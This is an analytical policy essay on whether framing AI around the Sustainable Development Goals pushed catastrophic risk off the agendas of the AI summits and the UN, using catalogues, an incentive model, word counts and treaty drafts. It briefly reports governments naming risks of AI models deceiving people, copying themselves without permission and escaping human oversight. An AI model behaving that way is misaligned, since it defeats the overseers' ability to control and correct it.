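The number of AI projects in the UN's catalogue of its own work rose from 406 in 2023 to 729 in 2024, according to the *UN Activities on AI Report 2024*, a summary by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Of the 2024 projects, 84% cited specific SDGs, and most addressed more than one. The five most common goals were growth and decent work (Goal 8), industry and innovation (9), reduced inequalities (10), peace and strong institutions (16), and partnerships (17). In the previous edition, ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, listed climate action among the top five but not growth and decent work.

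Work on AI-assisted terrorism would fit naturally under the goal on peace and strong institutions, which is in the top five. But that goal also covers courts, corruption and access to information, and a high total doesn't show which of these subjects the projects address. UN DESA breaks the projects down by goal, partner and output, none of which separates projects on catastrophic risk from the rest, so readers can't tell from the published totals whether there are any.

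The AI programmes mapped onto the SDGs include those of bodies that deal with very large dangers. ITU's catalogue, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, has chapters on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, and each chapter has a heading for related SDGs. However, a nuclear agency's use of AI in its work does not mean that it is working on the risk from AI.

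Other catalogues use similar labels. The UN AI Resource Hub, on the website of ITU's AI for Good programme, has a searchable list of more than 700 initiatives, which UN staff can add to and update. IRCAI (2026), a research centre in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices, publishes project entries with a field for SDGs. The entry for an Ethiopian education tool lists only Goal 4, on education, while the entry for ImpactMapper, an American company, lists at least four goals, starting with poverty and hunger. A long list may mean that a project serves many goals, or that whoever filled in the form selected them too freely.

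Academic mappings rank the goals differently. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a systematic review, linked 44.4% of the uses it identified to industry and innovation, 27.2% to health and 13.7% to cities. It linked none directly to poverty, the goal governments most often put first in their own reports. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) mapped 48,163 research papers and placed almost 30,000 under industry and innovation, either alone or together with cities.

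Goal 9, industry and innovation, is prominent in all these lists, unsurprisingly, since almost any new AI system is an innovation. A safety laboratory, a warehouse robot and a frontier model could all be filed under it, so the label is of little use for the question here.

Most mappings are also vague about the kind of AI involved. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) criticises earlier surveys for failing to distinguish systematically between systems that predict, systems that generate content and agents that act on their own. A rainfall forecast and an autonomous agent might serve the same farmers and appear under the same goal, but only the agent raises the question of loss of control. Adding a new goal would not necessarily help. Goh and Vinuesa (2021), in *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, support an 18th SDG on digital technologies,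 but want regulation to focus on concrete applications instead of the technology in general. However, much of the concern about frontier AI is about what a model can do before anyone has chosen an application.

### When measured work displaces unmeasured work

A catalogue that hides the laboratory can close it only if the labels or indicators change what people do. Economists have a standard model of how this can happen. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

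The same reasoning applies to an official with two tasks. Let *m* be the weekly hours on the crop-advice service, which an indicator measures, and *u* the hours on catastrophic risk, which nothing measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra reward. Say this official is happy to work 10 hours, and that the personal cost of any other total is ½(*m* + *u* − 10)². The ministry pays a reward *r* for each measured hour, in money or in prospects of promotion. The official then chooses the hours that maximise

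*r* × *m* − ½(*m* + *u* − 10)².

With no reward (*r* = 0), the official works 10 hours and does not mind how to split them, so the ministry can ask for 6 on crops and 4 on catastrophic risk. When *r* = 3, the official moves all 4 hours to crops, because an hour on catastrophic risk is just as tiring but earns nothing. The official then adds hours until the added strain of another hour equals the reward for it, at *m* − 10 = 3, and ends up working 13 hours on crops and none on catastrophic risk.

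For a job that is worthless without the unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage and no performance reward at all. But a ministry has other ways to protect the neglected task:

| Arrangement | Hours on crops | Hours on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 6 | 4 |
| Reward of 3 for crops only | 13 | 0 |
| The same reward, with 4 hours reserved for catastrophic risk | 9 | 4 |
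| Reward of 3 for both tasks | 8 | 5 |
| Reward of 3 for crops only, where each task makes the other easier | 10 | 6 |

Reserving the hours works because the official cannot spend them on the other task. A protected budget prevents the same shift within a department, as does giving the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group the easily measured tasks in one job and put the rest in another. For the two invented programmes, this would mean separate staff and budgets.

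A second indicator is harder to get right. If the rewards are equal, the official works 13 hours and accepts any split, so the ministry could request 8 and 5. If the reward for catastrophic risk fell to 2.9, all 13 hours would go back to crops. The indicator must also be reasonably accurate. Officials who dislike risking their pay would want compensation for a noisy measure, and "attacks prevented" would be very noisy. The reward for one task should therefore be weaker when the other task is harder to measure.

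The last row needs a different cost function because, in that case, doing more of one task makes the other easier. Let *a* and *b* be the changes in hours from 6 on crops and 4 on catastrophic risk, and let the personal cost be ½*a*² + ½*b*² − ½*ab*. The final term lowers the cost of doing more of both. With *r* = 3, the official's best choice is *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, so the reward for crop advice also increases the time spent on catastrophic risk.

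Melamed and Ladd want experts to evaluate AI models before and after their use in public services, with new skills in government and independent evaluators. People who learn to test an AI farm adviser for bad advice may find it easier to test a model for dangerous knowledge, so a development programme that pays for those skills could also strengthen work on catastrophic risk. But if the farm tests take up all the evaluators' time, they would crowd out that work.

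The shift from 4 hours to zero depends on strong assumptions. An official who cared about catastrophe would keep some time for it, and a government can hire more staff when one person's hours run out. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite concerns how firms design jobs. For example, electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents elsewhere. That fits the theory, but it does not show how much unmeasured work a reward displaces, let alone in an AI ministry.

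When the model is applied to the SDGs, its most doubtful assumption is that officials are rewarded for progress on the goals. Governments have moved little money to meet them, so the reward *r* is probably close to zero for most officials, and at zero the model predicts no displacement. The reward would be higher in an AI office whose donor pays by results, or whose head needs good SDG figures to keep the job.

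In companies, profit is likely to be the stronger reward. Vinuesa and colleagues expect funding for AI research to follow commercial interests, and they worry that projects useful for the SDGs will lose funding if they are not expected to earn enough. A company under that pressure might drop both the farm service and the laboratory.

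## Did the AI summits drop catastrophic risk when they took up development?

Because nobody records how officials divide their time, the table compares four statements that governments signed and published: the Bletchley Declaration, from the UK government; the leaders' text in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024); the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025); and the New Delhi declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The word counts leave out titles and closing lists of signatories, and include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

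| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | about 1,135 | about 680 | about 795 | about 915 |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 57 states and 15 organisations | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund |
| "Risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "Catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Development" | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
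| The SDGs by name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Most concrete commitment | Support for a research network on frontier AI safety | Support for new or larger AI safety institutes | A platform and incubator for AI in the public interest | None beyond voluntary initiatives |

"Risk" appears about 16 times per 1,000 words in the Bletchley text, 6 times in the Seoul text, once in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text. "Safety" is about as frequent in the Seoul text as in the Bletchley text, falls by more than half in the Paris text and is absent from the New Delhi text. "Catastrophic" appears only in the Bletchley text.

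The references to the SDGs don't support the conclusion these numbers might suggest, that talk of development displaced the other words. All three texts that name the goals also discuss safety, and the Bletchley signatories warned of catastrophe as well. The New Delhi declaration does none of these things. Four texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the Paris signatories cited the goals in their first paragraph but mentioned risk only once. Still, naming the SDGs is clearly different from stressing growth, and a government can do either without the other.

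The count for "development" is even less reliable. Four of the five uses in the Bletchley text concern the progress of countries, as in "development gap", but only one of the eleven in the New Delhi text does, in "economic and social development". The rest refer to workforce development, research and development, or the building of AI systems and initiatives. The Bletchley text therefore uses the word more often to mean the progress of countries, although the New Delhi text is mainly about growth and access to technology.

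### The missing risk thresholds

The leaders' text understates the concern about extreme dangers at the Seoul summit. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed a longer statement, which is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The statement contains the word "risk" more than 20 times. The ministers described two kinds of "severe" risk in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had, although they did not use the word "catastrophic". One was that a model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other was that a model might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

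India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among the countries that agreed to this ministers' statement, which also refers to the SDGs. So a text could address loss of control, cite the SDGs and still win the support of several developing countries. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed as agreeing to the ministers' statement.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without extra safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. TVC News reported that governments and AI companies had agreed to define such limits in Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no reference to the plan.

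This is the closest the summit texts come to a commitment on catastrophic risk that governments later dropped. The ministers had only expressed an "ambition" to develop proposals, so no government broke a firm promise by letting it lapse. But the ambition had a specific subject and a deadline, so its disappearance is better evidence that the summits dropped catastrophic risk than a falling word count is.

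The Paris signatories kept little else on the subject. The only risks they agreed to keep addressing were those to information integrity. Two of the four uses of "safety" in their statement are in a sentence praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits for past work. The columnist Olson complained that "you had to squint" to find anything related to safety.

### What was left of safety in New Delhi

India organised its summit around seven pillars, which it called chakras. The declaration has a passage on each, and each passage refers to at least one voluntary initiative:

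- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform on which countries can share ways to spread the use of AI.
- **Trustworthiness:** the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices.
- **Energy efficiency:** principles for efficient AI systems and a playbook on resilient infrastructure.
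- **Science:** an international network of institutions that use AI in research.
- **Access to AI resources:** a charter on wider access to the basic resources for building and using AI.
- **Economic growth and social good:** the Global AI Impact Commons, which helps countries to copy successful uses of AI.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, once in the Paris statement, and never in the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul leaders' text. The signatories only "take note" of most initiatives, which doesn't oblige them to join.

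In the passage on trustworthiness, titled "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation and promote the public interest. One clause closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley, but its subject is vaguer and it no longer expresses urgency. In 2023 governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the "potential risks" of frontier AI. In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

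The wording was stronger during preparations for the summit. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published a week earlier, the working group on this pillar was called "Safe and Trusted AI". Brazil and Japan chaired it, and it was due to produce the Trusted AI Commons and a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration includes the commons but no global framework, and its title has "secure" where the working group's had "safe". Both changes would have suited the US, whose delegation rejected global governance of AI, but the published text does not show who asked for them.

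Safety got more attention at the event than in the declaration. Brookings describes several discussions of AI testing and governance involving civil society groups, including AI Safety Connect and The Future Society. Participants discussed how hard it is to test new capabilities when models already get top scores on existing tests. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held a panel on a reporting scheme for AI developers. Transformer reported that researchers from South Africa, India and Brazil planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety at the summit.

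Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the 2026 International AI Safety Report, presented it in New Delhi. The report is a product of the summit series, and ministers in Seoul took note of an interim version. The Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention it, but work on it continued. The 2026 edition reviews evidence on the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, including risks from agents. It also covers practical safeguards, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain ability. Scientists were therefore still discussing the thresholds that ministers had failed to deliver in Paris.

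Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, write that as the official programmes moved away from governance and safety, gatherings outside them became more established venues for people who work on AI ethics and safety. They count 600,000 participants at the New Delhi summit, twice the number that Brookings gives, compared with 100 at Bletchley and over 1,000 in Paris. With that many participants, New Delhi could easily have had more hours of discussion about catastrophic risk than Bletchley, but far fewer ministers would have been present for them.

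### Miailhe and Singh on dilution

Before the New Delhi summit opened, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told Transformer he was slightly worried that the wider agenda would cause "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". The summit had seven themes, called chakras, and he thought a good consultant would advise the organisers to push one, or maybe two.

Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's IndiaAI Mission and one of the summit's lead organisers, disputed the criticism. He called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive" and said the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". He also said the conversation had moved on since Bletchley because, although organisers still recognised the risks, "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

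The two positions are compatible. Miailhe worried about the share of attention safety would get, and Singh pointed out that it would get some. If safety was one subject among seven, Miailhe was right that attention to it was diluted, and the side events support Singh's claim that it was still present. Neither showed whether the total amount of serious work on safety had gone up or down.

Singh's remark that the worst had not happened is a poor reason to give catastrophic risk less prominence. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 98% chance of not happening over two years. Transformer noted that, shortly before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

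Transformer itself is more critical than Miailhe. It argues that the relatively small groups at Bletchley and Seoul achieved concrete commitments, and that the summits lost this advantage when they tried to include everyone and everything. DFRLab, a research group that studies digital technology and politics, is more forgiving. It accepts that the New Delhi declaration has no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards, but notes that earlier summits set no binding standards either. It also welcomes the emphasis on health, farming and education as a corrective to a debate that had focused too narrowly on existential risk and corporate competition.

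DFRLab is right about binding rules, but the earlier summits produced more on safety. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits them with national safety institutes, the international scientific report and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made those commitments in Seoul. They were voluntary too, but the companies agreed to present frameworks for managing risk by the Paris summit. The New Delhi declaration contains no commitment this demanding for frontier developers.

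Velasco and colleagues anticipated this problem in a policy memo written mostly before the Paris summit. They described three possible scopes for the summits, which could cover only the governance of advanced AI, advanced AI and its opportunities, or advanced AI and a broad range of other topics. They placed Seoul in the second group and Paris in the third. They thought the summits could add the benefits of advanced AI without losing focus, but that adding subjects such as misinformation in general could draw them into disputes that had little to do with the most capable models.

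They proposed splitting the series into two tracks. Countries with advanced AI industries and the leading companies would discuss the governance of frontier models on one, and a much wider group would discuss AI in the public interest on the other. This resembles the economists' advice to put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, because it reserves time for catastrophic risk that no other topic can take. Lucia Velasco later gave Transformer a blunter reason for the split, which is that an AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with countries far behind it in AI.

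A drawback of the proposal is that its list of 16 possible members for the first track includes India but leaves out Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, all of which had joined the warning at Bletchley. Miailhe, Bengio and others who wrote the memo already thought frontier AI deserved priority. They offered the memo as practical advice and did not test how summit size affects results.

Other critics in New Delhi had a different complaint. Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the summit treated technology companies as the equals of governments (Krishnan, 2026, *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*). Alanoca and Okolo similarly criticise the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions on the day the chief executives came. On this view, development also lost out, because the promise to democratise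 AI left little room to discuss who would hold power over it.

### What a crowded agenda does to attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined why governments take up some problems and ignore others that are just as serious. He described three separate processes: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and political conditions change with elections and the public mood. An issue rises to the top of the agenda when all three favour it at once, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly. Leaders may feel they have dealt with the problem, fail to agree on anything, or lose office.

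Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from the limits of attention in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A government's specialists can work on many subjects at once, but its leaders can take up only a few. Most subjects therefore stay with specialists for years and change slowly, until a crisis or a new image (the public's common understanding of a policy) brings the leaders back. Nuclear power, for example, went from a symbol of progress to a symbol of danger.

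Adding topics to a summit leaves less time for each. In a two-day meeting with 16 working hours, for example, a single topic gets all 16 hours, while seven equal topics get a little over two hours each. Adding delegations also takes up time. If each makes a five-minute opening statement, the 29 at Bletchley need almost two and a half hours, and 92 need more than seven and a half. Organisers can add days and run sessions in parallel, as India did, but a head of government can attend only one session at a time.

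More parties also make it harder to agree on a text. Velasco and colleagues warn that opening the summits to every country would risk "watered-down outcomes".

These ideas predict roughly what happened. Leaders paid less attention to catastrophic risk, while specialists carried on with the safety report and model testing. But the prediction would be the same for any six additional topics, because six sessions on energy, copyright or the future of work would take up as much time as six on development. If the problem was a crowded agenda, development was responsible only to the extent that it added topics.

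Kingdon's account also implies that catastrophic risk would probably have lost some ground after 2023 even if the summits had kept a narrow agenda. The Bletchley summit followed a burst of alarm about AI, and such bursts rarely last. By the same reasoning, a fresh alarm could bring leaders' attention back to the subject even if governments didn't change how they talk about development. Both theories come from studies of US politics, so applying them to international summits is an analogy, though a fairly close one when it comes to leaders' time.

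### Why safety receded before the series reached India

Each change of theme came with a change of host. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain made safety the theme of the first summit and co-hosted the second with South Korea. Safety lost its central place at the Paris summit, the first that Britain did not help to run. Velasco and colleagues also warned that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in the safety of advanced AI.

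President Emmanuel Macron wanted France's summit to convey optimism and opportunity instead of risk management, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. He used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes it as a contest over who could pay for computing power and bring AI into industry. India had similar ambitions a year later, and one of the three goals Singh gave for the New Delhi summit was to present India as a provider of AI services to the world.

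Commercial competition therefore fits the timing well, because it was prominent in Paris, where the language on risk shrank sharply, and again in New Delhi. It is hard to separate from the hosts' interests, because attracting investment was one of their main aims.

The US position is a weaker explanation for Paris. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates there that too much regulation could hold the industry back, and his government refused to sign the statement. But the leaders in Seoul had already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy of the Paris statement that the Council sent to national delegations on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. Vance's speech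 came too late to influence the theme and probably too late to influence the text. American negotiators may have pressed for weaker language earlier, but if so, the drafters weakened the text without getting the US to sign.

The US did sign the declaration in New Delhi. The text repeatedly uses "voluntary" and "non-binding" and does not mention global governance, as one would expect if it had to be acceptable to the US government. Brookings concludes that the Trump administration may support such cooperation while opposing formal global governance. American objections are a plausible cause of the 2026 wording, but they cannot explain why France chose a different theme in 2024.

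Britain's behaviour is harder to interpret. It also refused to sign in Paris, saying the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is weaker on both points. Its government may have lowered its expectations of the summits, or it may have seen no harm in signing a text that required so little.

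The texts only partly support the idea that wider membership weakened the language, as theories of negotiation would suggest. The number of states did rise as the language weakened, from 28 at Bletchley to 57 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. But only ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul leaders' text, which does not mention catastrophe. The 28 countries at Bletchley, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, accepted much stronger language. In Paris, the two best-known refusals came from Britain and the US, both founding members of the series, which suggests that newcomers were not the main obstacle.

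Timing alone doesn't rule out the development framing as a cause, though, because that framing was also present in Paris. The Paris signatories wrote that they had acted to bridge digital divides by speeding up progress towards the SDGs, and one of their stated priorities was to make AI more accessible. India co-chaired that summit. Over the same two days, Paris produced a commercial message in its speeches about investment and a development message in its statement about inclusion. The texts don't show which message did more to displace the risk thresholds, or whether the thresholds would have survived without either.

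By the time India took over, the summit text named only risks to information integrity and otherwise referred to safety in general terms. The development theme in New Delhi therefore removed no wording about catastrophe from the Paris text. At most, it kept out wording that a different host might have restored.

### Catastrophic risk returns in other forums

Governments took up catastrophic risk again in 2026, but outside the summit series. In June, Macron urged the G7 group of wealthy democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI. WGAU (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did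 not sign that appeal, but seven weeks later it hosted a meeting that produced a separate one.

In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026), signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the dangers of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and all sides promised to share warnings about serious incidents.

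The text also has a good deal about benefits. It begins by calling for AI that is "widely available to all" and presents safety as the foundation for wider adoption. It does not mention the SDGs or the needs of developing countries, so it links safety to growth but hardly at all to development in poorer countries.

The commitments are weaker than the language. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, so the thresholds ministers planned in 2024 were still missing. The criticism in the headline came from CeSIA, a French safety group. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

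Membership was small, and published lists of members differ. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Seven of the nine governments on the Dutch list, all but Bahrain and Sierra Leone, had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. That declaration does not contain the word "risk", yet within nine months the same seven had also signed a text that names loss of control. The omission in New Delhi was therefore a poor guide to what they were willing to sign elsewhere. It may have reflected what 90 countries could agree on or what the host had asked them to discuss, and the governments' own concern may have grown in the meantime.

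France's change is the most striking. Macron hosted both the Paris summit of 2025 and the meeting of November 2026, and by the second he was warning of "real risks to our collective security". The texts from the two meetings, less than two years apart, differed sharply on catastrophic risk. France still wanted investment in AI, which weakens the idea that a host's economic interests determine how a summit treats that risk. The change fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in this case one that reopened as AI advanced. However, the second meeting was also much smaller and had safety as its declared purpose, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

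Britain wants a larger group to take up the subject. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
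- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The fourth guardrail brings benefits into an agreement that is otherwise about control. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa as well as the US and China, so the negotiations will test whether large developing economies still accept language like Bletchley's. Britain has only proposed the compact so far. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the compact needs the US and China to join, and neither signed the Paris Call.

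The summit series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, announced the dates in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants to stress participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries, and hopes to connect standard-setting more closely with science and practical uses. Rösti outlined these priorities before the autumn's appeals on loss of control, and Switzerland has time to add to them. If the Geneva declaration covers both access for poorer countries and loss of control, it will be the first text in the series to do so since the ministers' statement in Seoul.

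## Has catastrophic risk lost ground at the United Nations?

The AI summits changed host, guest list and theme each time, which makes it hard to say why their texts changed. By contrast, the UN General Assembly has the same 193 members every year, each with one vote, and most of them are developing countries. Development is one of the UN's central purposes, and the Assembly adopted the SDGs. If a development framing pushes catastrophic risk off agendas anywhere, the effect should be visible there.

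The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind its members, but they matter because they create new bodies, set the terms of later negotiations and record what nearly every government will accept.

### Two resolutions in four months

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The US drafted it and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the Assembly that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that could undercut political debate, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, so by "existential" she probably did not mean human extinction.

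In the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), members resolved to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to speed up progress on the SDGs. They defined such AI as reliable, explainable and "sustainable development oriented", among other things. The word "safe" is therefore an even weaker sign of concern about catastrophe in UN texts than in summit declarations.

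Members said that badly designed or malicious AI could hold back the SDGs, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, damage the integrity of information and undercut human rights. Their list ends with accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", which are the closest it gets to severe harm. Yet several measures they encouraged would also help against a catastrophe, including testing for risks before deployment, ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and investment in physical security. These clauses would cover a laboratory that checks whether models can help make biological weapons as well as an office that checks them for bias.

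One clause gives some support to the fear that development goals crowd out concern about catastrophic risk. Members stressed that the standard for safe AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and fair access to its benefits. Governments probably asked for this because they thought safety rules might hinder these goals.

China led the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), calls for more training, technology and finance for developing countries, and describes the eradication of poverty as the greatest global challenge for sustainable development.

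The Chinese resolution takes part of its wording on risk from the American one. Both refer to the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI, but the American text follows this with the long list of harms, while the Chinese text mentions only "potential risks and challenges".

The Chinese resolution had a narrower subject than the American one, so comparing them doesn't show that concern about severe risk faded within four months. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and described his own as a text on capacity building. Members also reaffirmed the American resolution in the preamble to the Chinese one, so none of its safety clauses lapsed. The UN had agreed a second text that was mostly about development, which diluted concern about severe risk but did not crowd it out.

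### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024, world leaders recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an annex to the Pact for the Future. This wording leaves more room for catastrophic risk than that of either earlier resolution. In the compact's next sentence, they recognised the need to identify and reduce risks and to keep technology under human oversight, "in ways that advance sustainable development".

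Development still comes first in the Compact. The first of its five objectives is to close digital divides and speed up progress on the SDGs, and the fifth is to improve the international governance of AI. Nearly every commitment ends with the numbers of the goals it serves. The commitment to human oversight of AI is labelled "all SDGs", while the commitment to create a scientific panel on AI is labelled only with SDG 17, the goal on partnerships. That label has no obvious link to catastrophic risk, but it did not stop the panel from later warning of catastrophe.

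The objective on AI in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* became softer during the negotiations. In the zero draft, governments would "govern" emerging technologies, including AI, "for humanity". In the first revision they would "strengthen international governance" of them, and in the adopted text they "enhance" it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, describes complaints that the whole Compact grew vaguer as diplomats looked for wording that everyone could accept. These critics were worried about human rights, which suggests that other causes lost sharp language too.

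### What consensus does to wording

The Assembly usually tries to adopt resolutions on AI by consensus, which means that no member insists on a vote. A simple calculation shows why this favours bland language. Suppose that each government has a 1% chance of refusing a particular phrase, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each government:

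- with 28 governments, the number of countries at Bletchley, 0.99²⁸ ≈ 75%;
- with 193 governments, 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 14%.

Real governments do not decide independently. Many developing countries negotiate through a bloc, the Group of 77, and a majority can outvote an objector. United Nations records show that at the 2025 meeting where the Assembly created the AI panel, it passed another text with only the US voting against. But sponsors who want every country's support have to avoid wording that even a few countries would reject.

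Diplomats do this partly by reusing phrases that governments have already accepted. "Safe, secure and trustworthy", for example, appears in both resolutions of 2024, in the Compact and in the 2025 resolution on the panel. Diplomats also choose broad nouns, add exceptions, or leave the hard decision to a later meeting.

The same habits weaken promises on development. In both 2024 resolutions, countries would share technology only "on mutually agreed terms", and in the Compact leaders asked for "voluntary" ways to finance AI capacity. Promises on both development and risk are soft, whereas one would expect firm promises on development if it had displaced risk in these negotiations.

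All the texts also exclude military AI, so the UN's main process on AI does not cover some possible routes to catastrophe, including autonomous weapons and the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. The exclusion became stricter over time. The third draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) excluded military AI from the resolution on the panel. Three weeks later, the fourth draft extended the exclusion to all the work of the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The drafts do not show who asked for this. A government that wants AI for its clinics has no obvious reason to shield armies from scrutiny, so the interests of military powers are a more likely cause than a focus on development.

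### How negotiators trimmed the scientific panel

The Compact left the details of the panel and the Dialogue for later, and diplomats spent the first eight months of 2025 settling them. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sums up the first consultations. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, commented line by line on the zero draft (ICC 2025). CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, both from websites that follow digital diplomacy, describe the revisions. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) on 26 August.

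| Version (2025) | The panel's task | What the Dialogue would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, February | Assess opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; give early warnings; start research on capacity gaps | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, March | Assess the same four things; identify capacity gaps and biases in models | A summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, May | Summarise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts; report to a new Plenary on AI | A declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt |
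| Second revision, June | The same, but without prescribing policy; no Plenary | A chapter on AI governance in a later review of the Compact |
| Third revision, June | The same | A separate resolution on AI governance before that review |
| Adopted text, August | The same | "Common understandings" on priority areas, as an input to that review |

The panel lost its explicit duties to assess capabilities and give early warnings, both of which would have been useful against catastrophic risk. But it also lost the task of starting research on capacity gaps, which mattered most to developing countries. Governments seem to have wanted a weaker panel in general. Some outsiders also wanted limits. ICC asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research, and the adopted text confines it to existing work. ICC's stated reasons, which included avoiding duplication, did not involve putting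 development ahead of safety.

The adopted resolution made up for some of the cuts to development by including a paragraph on how the panel and the Dialogue will help improve capacity building, but it did not restore the early warnings. This is a small but real difference in favour of development.

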